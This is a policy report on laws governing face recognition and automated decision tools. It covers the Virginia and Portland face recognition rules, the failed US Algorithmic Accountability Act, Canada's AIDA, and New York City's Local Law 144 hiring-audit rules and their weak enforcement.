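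Virginia police forces could not start using face recognition until the state police had published a model policy, due by 1 January 2023. Forces had to file reports for 2023 and 2024, but the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that none had reported using the technology. The state police had the software throughout 2022 and 2023 but reported no use of it, and gave it up in March 2024.

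The department also surveyed 199 local and campus forces and analysed 154 replies. Three forces said they had used face recognition without publicly reporting it. Two had withheld their reports to protect continuing investigations, which the law allows, and one had not known it had to report. The public reports therefore understate use, though probably not by much unless the forces that did not reply are very different. Most of the others had never considered the technology, usually because they lacked money or the idea had not come up. Only a handful blamed the paperwork. Imposing the ban and then lifting it therefore probably made little difference to most of Virginia's police.

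Virginia's authorisation to use face recognition may have been due to expire on 1 July 2026. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *FRT Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements* gives that date as the expiry of the authorisation, but the department's 2025 report applies it only to the reporting duty. The Code of Virginia still carried the 2022 wording for campus police in mid-July 2026, which suggests that the authorisation remained in force after that date.

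### Bans that stayed on the books

Boston, Minneapolis, and Portland, Oregon, adopted bans in 2020 or early 2021. The Boston and Minneapolis bans restrict only public bodies. The Markup examined 17 bans in January 2021 and found that officials in six cities, including Boston, acknowledged gaps through which police could still get face recognition results. A police spokesman in Madison, Wisconsin, said officers could use results from businesses. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, accepted results from other police forces but not from businesses.

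Portland's 2020 rules went furthest, barring face recognition both by the city and by private businesses in places open to the public, such as restaurants and shops, unless a business needs it to comply with another law. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, its first lobbying there. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exemptions for banks, hotels, airlines and retailers, among others, and the Oregon Bankers Association wanted to be able to give police evidence of robberies. The city included businesses anyway. Portland's code also lets an injured person sue the business for damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater, a means of enforcement that most police bans lack.

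The Security Industry Association, a trade group, has used Portland as a warning. Its *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022) noted that four months into the ban, the mayor was urging the public to "unmask" people responsible for violence at demonstrations. The appeal shows that the police had not identified these people, but it does not show that face recognition software would have done so, especially if they wore masks.

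Massachusetts and Maine restricted face recognition without banning it completely. A Massachusetts law of December 2020 generally requires police to get a court order and have a state agency or the FBI run the search. Maine's 2021 law forbids most government use but lets police ask the state's motor vehicle bureau or the FBI for a search in serious cases. Both laws regulate requests for searches, so the New Orleans argument about "use" would be hard to make in either state. Vermont, which had banned nearly all police use, added an exception in 2021 for investigating child sex crimes, according to Dave.

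How well police obey these laws is much harder to establish than what the laws forbid. Breaches may become known only if journalists or activists go through police records, as in New Orleans.

### How many bans there are, and whether they affect crime

No single count covers bans passed, repealed and still standing. Dave reported that about two dozen state and local governments restricted face recognition between 2019 and 2021. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), updated in December 2025, counted 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states with laws on the subject. That total includes laws that only set conditions, so the number of outright bans must be lower. The Post, using the association's figures, reported in May 2025 that four states and at least 19 cities in nine other states explicitly barred their police from using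 face recognition for live identification.

Repeals are hard to count, but New Orleans and Virginia are clear cases. California's 2019 ban on face recognition in police body cameras was set to expire on 1 January 2023, and law enforcement resisted the ACLU's attempt to make it permanent. Other places rejected proposed bans. The council in West Lafayette, Indiana, did so twice within about six months.

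Neither side has much evidence about crime. The ACLU of Louisiana said in 2022 that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted having no evidence that face recognition would reduce violence. Dave's figure of a 67% increase in homicide reports over two years does not show that the ban did harm, because that period began before the ban took effect. By May 2025 violent crime was at historic lows in New Orleans, but also across much of the country, and the authorised searches had helped with one arrest since October 2022. Project NOLA's alerts may have contributed to more arrests, but measuring their effect would require the list of cases, which neither Lagarde nor the police have published.

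## Two national bills that never passed: the US Algorithmic Accountability Act and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Unlike the rules in San Francisco, New Orleans and Virginia, two much broader national proposals in the US and Canada never became law. They would have covered private companies in most parts of the economy. Companies that used software to make decisions about people would have had to carry out impact assessments, studying the harm this might do and recording how they were reducing it. Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no version got out of committee. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) had the government's support, but it was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended.

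### Four versions of the American bill

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the first version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the Senate in April 2019, and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced it in the House. Wyden called it "a critical first step", according to the Congressional Record. The bill directed the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, to write rules requiring studies of high-risk decision software and of how companies protected personal data. The EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy act both influenced the bill, according to *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

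The 2019 bill's definition of "high-risk" was long and loose, covering any system that posed a "significant risk" to privacy or security and any that monitored a large public place. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to this breadth in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019). In February 2022 the sponsors introduced a rewritten bill that replaced "high-risk" with "critical decisions", meaning those with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect on a consumer's life" in eight listed areas, such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) kept the same definitions and main duties.

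| | 2019 | 2022 and 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using the software | Over $50 million in yearly revenue, or data on over 1 million people or devices; also data brokers | Over $50 million in revenue or $250 million in equity value, or data on over 1 million people, households or devices used for such software | Same |
| Companies selling it | Same thresholds as users | Over $5 million in revenue or $25 million in equity value, if they supply a covered user | Same |
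| Decisions covered | Those involving "high-risk" systems | "Critical decisions" in eight areas, plus any the FTC adds | Same |
| Assessment | Description, costs and benefits, risks, safeguards | Detailed list of studies and records | Same, in 13 parts |
| Report to the FTC | None | Summary before first use and every year | Same |
| Public information | Only what the company chose to publish | FTC repository and yearly report | Same |
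| New FTC staff | None | 75 | 75 |

The duty to look for bias is one example of what the rewrite changed. Suppose a clothing retailer with $80 million in yearly sales buys a program that ranks job applicants from a vendor with $6 million in sales. Under the 2019 bill, the retailer would have had to study the program for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination, and reasonably address any problems it found. The vendor would have had no duty unless it held data on a million people. The retailer could have kept the study private, because the bill did not require it to report to the FTC.

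The 2022 version would have bound the vendor as well as the retailer. Both would have had to compare the program's performance for applicants by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics, including combinations of them, as far as they had the information, and explain their method, including any use of stand-ins such as ZIP codes. If the comparison showed a likely serious harm, the retailer would have had to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" it and record its reasons for any harm it left in place. Both companies would have had to send the FTC a summary that included the comparison.

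The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) imposes the same duty, but the 2025 House version applies to different software. The Senate bill covers any computation whose result serves as a basis for a decision, which would include a simple points score. The House bill applies to a "covered algorithm", which uses machine learning, language processing, AI or similar techniques, according to CongressDocket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, an unofficial summary. The House bill might therefore not apply to a retailer that ranked applicants with a basic scoring formula.

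The rest of the 2025 assessment is demanding as written. A company would have to describe the process the software replaces and that process's known failings, test the software before and during use, and document where its data came from. It would have to consult employees and outside groups, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why. It would also have to assess whether people receive notice, can opt out and can appeal.

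The Algorithmic Accountability Act's requirements had several limits, however. Companies would have to meet them only "to the extent possible", and could list the parts they found infeasible. They would keep the full assessments to themselves. The public repository would name the company, the kind of decision, the data sources and the types of metric used, but would not have to include the results of the bias tests. The FTC and state attorneys general could sue, but a rejected applicant could not sue under the bill. The bill would also cover only companies under the FTC's general jurisdiction, which excludes banks and airlines, so a bank's own lending software would largely fall outside it even though lending is on the list of critical decisions.

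The duties would not have applied until two years after the FTC wrote its regulations, and it would have had two years to write them. If Congress had passed the Senate bill on 25 June 2025, the day Wyden introduced it, companies might have had no duties until June 2029, and the public might have had no repository until the end of that year.

### Eight bills and no votes

Each version had a Senate bill and a House bill, and every sponsor was a Democrat. Most of the sponsor counts come from LegiScan, a legislative database, including its entry *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019). The 2023 counts come from the text of the Senate bill and from *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by Senator Ron Wyden's office.

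| Bill | Sponsors, all Democrats | Last action | Party chairing the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1108 (2019) | 2 | Referral to Senate Commerce Committee, 10 April 2019 | Republican |
| H.R. 2231 (2019) | 32 | Referral to a House subcommittee, 11 April 2019 | Democratic |
| S. 3572 (2022) | 10 | Referral to Senate Commerce Committee, 3 February 2022 | Democratic |
| H.R. 6580 (2022) | 40 | Referral to a House subcommittee, 4 February 2022 | Democratic |
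| S. 2892 (2023) | 12 | Referral to Senate Commerce Committee, 21 September 2023 | Democratic |
| H.R. 5628 (2023) | 15 at introduction | Referral within the House, September 2023 | Republican |
| S. 2164 (2025) | 8 | Referral to Senate Commerce Committee, 25 June 2025 | Republican |
| H.R. 5511 (2025) | 31 | Referral to House Energy and Commerce Committee, 19 September 2025 | Republican |

A bill in the US Congress goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. The chair can stop a bill by taking no action, and most bills are left waiting. Every unfinished bill lapses when a Congress ends after two years, and its sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number. LegiScan lists the 2022 Senate bill as "Introduced - Dead", and the last event it records is the bill's referral to committee on the day it was introduced. In late summer 2026, LegiScan still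 listed the 2025 House and Senate bills as pending.

Single-party sponsorship only partly explains why the Algorithmic Accountability Act never passed. Four of the eight bills went to committees that Democrats chaired, and in 2022 Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, but the party's leaders had other priorities. That summer the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 to approve a broad privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which contained much of the same idea. It would have required large holders of personal data to assess the harm their algorithms could do and report to the FTC. The privacy bill never reached the House floor, partly because California Democrats objected that it would displace their state's privacy law.

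Republicans and companies probably wanted federal law to displace state and local laws in return for accepting new federal duties. The last section of the Algorithmic Accountability Act instead preserves every "State, tribal, city, or local law", so a company would have had to follow the federal rules as well as any state or local ones.

Most bills in Congress fail, however. Rogers (2025), writing for the tracking service BillTrack50, counted 11,815 bills introduced in 2025, of which 274 succeeded, or about 2.3%. His figure for the previous Congress was 3.3%. Even these rates seem to overstate how many bills become law, because the 274 must include resolutions and other measures that aren't statutes. The annual defence act, signed that December, was only the sixtieth public law of the Congress, or about one for every 200 bills introduced. Some bills from 2025 could still pass in 2026, so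 the final rate will be a little higher.

There is less precise evidence on AI bills alone. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) described slow progress at the federal level, while the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 49 by 2023 and 131 by 2024. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that Congress had dozens of bills before it to regulate the industry or help it grow. At Rogers's rate, about one in fifty such bills would succeed. But a count of separate bills misses provisions included in larger ones. For example, the 2026 defence act included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

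### Attempts to stop the states

While the Act waited in committee, Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied the bar to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year compromise, abandoned it within about a day and then proposed removing the bar. On 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 (AgentScout, *Global AI Regulation Tracker*).

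Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, but Republican leaders failed to add it to the defence act, and the president issued his December order against state laws instead. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), a blog, described two more attempts that had made no progress by April 2026. H.R. 5388, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would impose a temporary moratorium on state AI laws that affect interstate commerce. A non-binding White House framework recommended that Congress stop states from regulating the development of AI models or holding developers liable for misuse by others.

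The most serious attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan had co-sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2023. In return, the 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, a bargain much like the one that had produced the 53–2 vote in 2022. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

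The main argument for preemption is that companies can't comply with a "patchwork" of fifty sets of rules. Before a House hearing in September 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) responded that very few of the 1,065 state AI bills in a Vanderbilt University database had become law. That was a fair reply at the time, but it has weakened since, because more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws in the current term by 1 July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. That total doesn't show how many of the laws conflict, which is what matters to a company operating in several states.

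### After the 2026 midterms

Hardly anyone expected Congress to act before the November elections. The only measure it could plausibly pass by then was a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but that progress would probably be slow.

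Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) makes a general forecast about federal AI law, predicting that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the variety of state laws. The Algorithmic Accountability Act lapses with the old Congress on 3 January, so Wyden and Clarke would need to introduce a fifth version.

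A fifth version would have friendlier committee chairs, but so did four of the eight earlier bills. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The FTC would also have to write the rules, and it is unlikely to write strict ones on bias. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the agency published a draft policy statement that month warning that companies that design chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs could breach the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

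### Canada's government bill

Canada's bill began with far better prospects. In June 2022 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, introduced AIDA as one of three acts in Bill C-27. The other two would have overhauled privacy law for businesses. Under AIDA, those responsible for a "high-impact system" would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, monitor whether their precautions worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if it was likely to cause serious harm. Companies that breached these duties would have faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the most serious offences, the maximum was C$25 million or 5%.

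AIDA did not define a high-impact system, which the cabinet would have done later by regulation. Wyden's bill also left details to an agency, but it listed eight areas of life, so an employer or a landlord could tell that it was probably covered, while a Canadian employer could not tell this from AIDA. In March 2023 the department published a companion document listing factors it would consider, and it expected the regulations to take about two years. Ministers defended the gap as flexibility for a fast-changing technology. Critics replied that Parliament was voting on penalties without knowing who would face them.

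Critics also objected that the government had not held a public consultation on AIDA before introducing it, and that the bill's definition of harm covered individuals but not groups or society. They also objected that the industry minister, whose department promotes the AI industry, would have enforced the act with help from a commissioner drawn from the same department.

The House of Commons sent C-27 to its industry committee in April 2023. That autumn Champagne conceded much of the argument, and on 28 November he gave the committee the full text of his amendments. They defined seven classes of high-impact system:

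- employment decisions
- decisions on whether to provide a service, and at what price
- the processing of biometric information
- content moderation and ranking on online platforms
- healthcare and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

The amendments also added duties for general-purpose AI systems and strengthened the commissioner's role. They addressed the main criticism, but they came seventeen months after the bill was introduced, and some witnesses had already testified about a text the minister was about to replace.

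The committee started its line-by-line votes in 2024 with the privacy part of C-27 and never reached AIDA. The Liberals had a minority in the Commons and could not speed up the votes on their own. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. This ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including C-27. The House can agree to revive such bills in the next session, but an election followed in April.

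The new government chose not to bring AIDA back. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025, wanted lighter rules and more emphasis on adoption. By the end of 2025, the government had not introduced a replacement bill. Canada still had a voluntary code for makers of advanced generative AI, launched by the government in September 2023, along with a small AI safety institute and existing general laws. Some provinces also had their own rules. Quebec already required companies to tell people about decisions that software makes without human involvement.

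AIDA and the Algorithmic Accountability Act failed in different ways. Champagne had a department to draft AIDA, a promised place on the parliamentary timetable and the authority to rewrite the text when it drew criticism. Wyden and Clarke had none of these and could not get a vote on their bill. But AIDA needed the government's support, which it lost when the prime minister changed. Wyden and Clarke could reintroduce their bill with little effort and without anyone's permission, and it has outlasted two changes of president.

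### Wording that survived

The clearest borrowing from the Algorithmic Accountability Act is in the U.S. Senate's *AI Civil Rights Act*, which would ban algorithmic discrimination. Its list of covered areas ends with any other opportunity that has "a comparable legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life, as the FTC determines. This closely follows the catch-all in the earlier bill's 2022 definition of a critical decision, though the list adds areas such as public benefits and voting. The 2025 House version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in turn borrowed the term "covered algorithm", which the 2022 privacy bill and the Senate's AI Civil Rights Act had both used. Clarke sponsored the House versions of both current bills, and the U.S. Congress' *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) shares its vocabulary of "consequential" actions with her Algorithmic Accountability Act.

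Evidence of borrowing in enacted laws is weaker. Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it applied, required impact assessments for decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect". The resemblance to Wyden's bill could equally have come from a shared source, since the EU's data protection regulation had used nearly the same phrase since 2016 and state privacy laws had copied it by 2021.

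Canada's bill mostly took definitions from others. The 2023 amendments aligned its definition of AI with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, the same term AIDA used. The shared term is weak evidence of influence, since Korea's legislators could have chosen it independently.

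### The argument over compulsory assessments

Supporters mostly argue that people don't know when software has made a decision about them, so they can't challenge it. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America described a "vast information imbalance" when Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office (2025) announced the latest House bill. Consumer Reports told Wyden's office in 2023 that the bill would help researchers and policymakers identify whom these technologies affect and how. EPIC (2025) has backed the bill since 2019 for its transparency and accountability requirements. The public repository is the strongest part of this case, because an assessment filed only with the FTC would do little for a rejected job applicant. With the repository, the applicant could look up the employer, learn that it used software and find any procedure for an appeal.

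The Center for Data Innovation preferred further study to legislation. It accused the sponsors of embracing the "precautionary principle", the idea of restricting a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The 2022 rewrite tied the duties to particular decisions, which partly addressed the center's complaint about breadth. It also made the paperwork much heavier and extended it to vendors with as little as $5 million in revenue. Whether the extra paperwork is worthwhile depends on whether writing an assessment leads a company to change its software, which neither side can settle from the bill's text.

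Critics of self-assessment doubt that it works, because the company chooses its own tests, judges its own results and reports only a summary. The 2025 US bill mentions independent auditing as one way to consult outsiders but doesn't require it. The 75 staff the bill would add to the FTC could check some of the reports, and a misleading report could expose a company to a lawsuit. But it would be hard to fault a company that tested carelessly and reported the results honestly.

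Canada has tried a similar requirement within its own government. Since April 2020, the Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, has required them to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. Departments answer a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at the higher ones, and must publish the result. They have published at most a few dozen. Few systems may fall under the directive, or departments may not be completing the forms. The public can't tell which because no outside regulator checks.

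## New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools

Like the Canadian government, New York City began with the software its own agencies used. A 2017 city law set up a task force to survey the agencies' "automated decision systems". The law covered any algorithm they used "to make or assist in making decisions". *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) called it the first law of its kind in a US city and predicted that others would follow.

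The task force could only make recommendations. In November 2020, Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who had served on it, said she had not yet seen the city act on the task force's advice about informing the public (Stoyanovich, 2020, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*). In 2026 the city still relied on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026), and the annual report that March listed a record number of tools.

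Stoyanovich testified in favour of a bill on hiring software that became Local Law 144 of 2021. The law put duties on private employers and gave the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) the power to fine them. A state audit has since documented how DCWP used that power.

### From bill to law

As introduced in early 2020, the bill put the main duty on sellers. Anyone selling a hiring tool in the city would have had to show that it had been audited for bias in the past year, and to offer buyers a free audit every year, according to *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The audit would have covered every group that the city's employment discrimination law protects, including older people, disabled people and caregivers, but the bill did not explain how to test for bias against all of them. The firm also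 noted that most employers had no legal duty to collect demographic data on applicants, so the data for such an audit often didn't exist.

That November, twelve civil rights, labour and community groups told the Council that they could not support the bill. Their letter, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Sale of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2020), objected that the bill would not penalise the sale or use of a tool that proved biased. The groups also wanted a private right of action, and feared that without one the law would be "little more than a dead letter". Stoyanovich supported the bill but wanted audits to test more than bias. She suggested that auditors also check whether a tool's criteria were relevant to the job, and whether it picked promising candidates better than a coin flip.

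The Council passed a revised bill on 10 November 2021, and the mayor let it become law without signing it. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) moved the duty from the seller to the employer or employment agency. Colorado's AI Act, which was repealed before it applied, would also have made employers and employment agencies responsible for the tools they used. DCWP adopted detailed rules for the New York law in 2023.

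| | Bill, 2020 | Law, 2021 | DCWP rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ensure an audit | The seller | The employer or agency | Same, but a vendor may arrange the audit |
| Tools covered | Software that automatically filters candidates to establish a preferred one | Software whose output is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement | Only if the output is the sole factor, the heaviest factor or overrules other conclusions |
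| Groups compared | All those protected by city law | Sex, race and ethnicity | Same, plus combinations of them |
| Results | Given to the buyer | Summary on the employer's website | Summary must give numbers, rates and ratios |
| Notice to candidates | Within 30 days of use | At least 10 business days before use | May be a general notice on the website |
| Alternative to the tool | Not mentioned | Candidates may request one | Employer need not provide one |

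The revision met some of the critics' demands. An independent party must do the audit, the public can see a summary, and applicants keep any existing right to sue. But the law created no new right to sue and no penalty for using a biased tool. The revision also dropped age, disability and the other protected groups from the required part of the audit, which weakened the law even though it solved part of the data problem.

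### "Substantially assist or replace"

The 2020 definition depended on what the software did, but the 2021 definition depends on what the employer does with the result, so the law can cover a program at one company but not at another. The law did not define "substantially", which left DCWP to do so.

DCWP's first draft, published in September 2022, covered a tool if the employer relied on its output alone, gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or used it "to overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in another way. The second draft, in December, removed the words "or modify", and the final rules also left them out. If a recruiter lowered an applicant's mark from seven to six out of ten after seeing a poor score from the software, the September draft would have required an audit. The final rules require one only if the software's score outweighs every other criterion.

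DCWP said it made the December change to give the definition more focus. But the final rules broadened the definition in one respect. The September draft covered only software whose developers had refined it by certain methods, such as cross-validation, and the final rules dropped this condition.

In practice, whether the law applies depends mostly on how much weight an employer gives the software. For example, the law would not cover a hotel chain that ranks applicants by a recruiter's reading of the résumé (40%), a written test (30%) and a software score (30%). It would cover the chain if the recruiter's and the software's weights were swapped. If all three counted equally, the law again would not apply, because the software would not outweigh the other criteria. Many employers have no formula. Their recruiters see a score beside each résumé and make up their minds, and the employer can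 argue that the score was one consideration among several. Applicants have no way to find out whether recruiters in fact follow the score.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. They do not have to register a tool, tell DCWP that they consider it exempt, or write down their reasons. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls the question "highly fact-specific" and advises companies to work through it with lawyers. A program that rejects applicants before any person has looked at them is plainly covered, even if people choose among those who remain. The law doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because DCWP counts only people who have already applied for a specific job as candidates.

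There is a reasonable case for a narrow test, because a law that covered every score a recruiter glanced at would make employers pay for yearly audits of tools that hardly affect anyone. The twelve groups had asked for a broader definition that included any system meant to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions, and the city's own 2017 law had used similar words for its agencies. Under either definition, the hotel chain would need an audit whatever weights it chose. DCWP could also have kept the narrow test and required employers to record how they applied it, so that inspectors could check.

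Drafting these rules delayed enforcement of the law. The Council had set the law to take effect on 1 January 2023, but DCWP published the second draft of the rules nine days before that date and held a hearing on it three weeks after. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, later testified that a bias audit had been a novel and undefined concept, that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

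### How a bias audit works

For a tool that sorts applicants into those who advance and those who don't, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group: the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. DCWP's rules include an invented example, from which these three groups come:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
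|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

White applicants have the highest rate, so every group's rate is divided by theirs. The ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of disparate impact. All three groups are above 0.80, but that threshold is not a legal test of discrimination. As the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project pointed out, federal agencies also use tests of statistical significance, and courts have refused to adopt any single measure.

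Local Law 144 sets no minimum score for a tool's bias audit. DCWP confirmed in its FAQ that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.40 can post that figure and keep using the tool without breaching this law. It might still breach general anti-discrimination laws, and a rejected applicant's lawyer would find the posted figure useful. An employer with a poor result therefore has a reason to conclude that its tool does not "substantially assist" hiring decisions and is not covered by the law.

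The rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race. In DCWP's example, white men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%. Native American women are the only combined group with a ratio below the federal line of 0.80. The tool selected 7 of 17, or 41.2%, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women are 0.7% of the 2,571 people in the example. The audit could therefore omit their ratio, although the summary would still have to give the number of applicants, the selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. The exclusion is defensible because a ratio based on so few people is weak evidence about the tool, but it also leaves the smallest groups with the least protection.

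Tools that give scores need a different calculation, which DCWP tightened after its first draft. The draft compared average scores, which can hide large differences when scores are bunched together. Suppose five men score 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and five women score 75, 76, 77, 78 and 84. The averages are 82 and 78, a ratio of 0.95, which is close to parity. The final rules instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which here is 80.5. Four of the men do and only one of the women does, so the ratio is 0.25. If the employer interviews the top half, the 0.25 ratio is much closer to how the women fare.

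Much else depends on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) noted that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. DCWP does not approve auditors, and it has set no standard for statistical significance or test data. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants. DCWP forbids employers to fill gaps in their data by inferring applicants' race or sex.

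An employer may also rely on an audit that pools several companies' data, provided it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The companies need not be hiring for similar jobs. For example, a tool might select 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for a warehouse company, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for a company hiring office staff. Each company's impact ratio is 0.50. In the pooled data, the tool has selected 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so both companies can report a ratio of 1.00.

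### What employers posted

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit summaries and notices that the law requires. Eighteen employers (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have used it and decided, rightly or wrongly, that it did not "substantially assist" their decisions, and some may have ignored the law. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a breach than a missing audit, because the rules let employers notify applicants by post or email instead of on their websites. The study's title refers to the difficulty of telling from outside whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt or in breach.

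The audits that did appear were nearly all favourable, with impact ratios above 0.80. Hiring tools may be less biased than critics feared. But employers with bad results could also have decided that their tools fell outside the law's definition, or stopped using tools that did badly, and stopping their use would be a success for the law. The published audits can't distinguish between these explanations, since poor results are the most likely to be missing.

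### An enforcement system that waited for complaints

DCWP had the legal means to go further. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so using one tool for a month could cost an employer up to $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a violation. The total would be small for a large company, but not trivial for the hotel chain if it had also failed to notify hundreds of applicants.

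The agency relied on complaints to find cases. Mayuga told the Council in June 2025, almost two years after enforcement began, that DCWP had not received a "significant number" of complaints, and promised to continue an "education-first approach". The small number is not surprising, because DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, along with details of the job and the suspected violation. Applicants who received no notice have the strongest complaint but are the least likely to be able to provide these details.

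People who tried to complain often could not get through. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published audit 2024-N-6, which examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline. According to DLA Piper, three-quarters of the calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. The auditors also criticised unclear instructions on DCWP's website. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, and DCWP should not have been reassured by it.

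DCWP had reviewed the public bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody had tested these in a hearing, and several may have been at one company. But even if half of them proved unfounded, DCWP would have missed most of the rest. The auditors blamed the way DCWP's staff worked. The agency had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office on possible violations, although that office had advised on the rules. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists incomplete documentation and limited proactive enforcement among the findings.

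The gap between one and 17 concerns companies that had published something. If DCWP looked only at posted audits, as DLA Piper's account suggests, it could not have caught an employer that used a tool and posted nothing. To find those employers, DCWP would have had to ask companies what software they used and how.

The state auditors called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". In its reply, the agency accepted most of their recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff in several divisions and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools "where appropriate". This last promise may matter most, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the software can judge whether the employer was right to call itself exempt.

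### What changed in 2026

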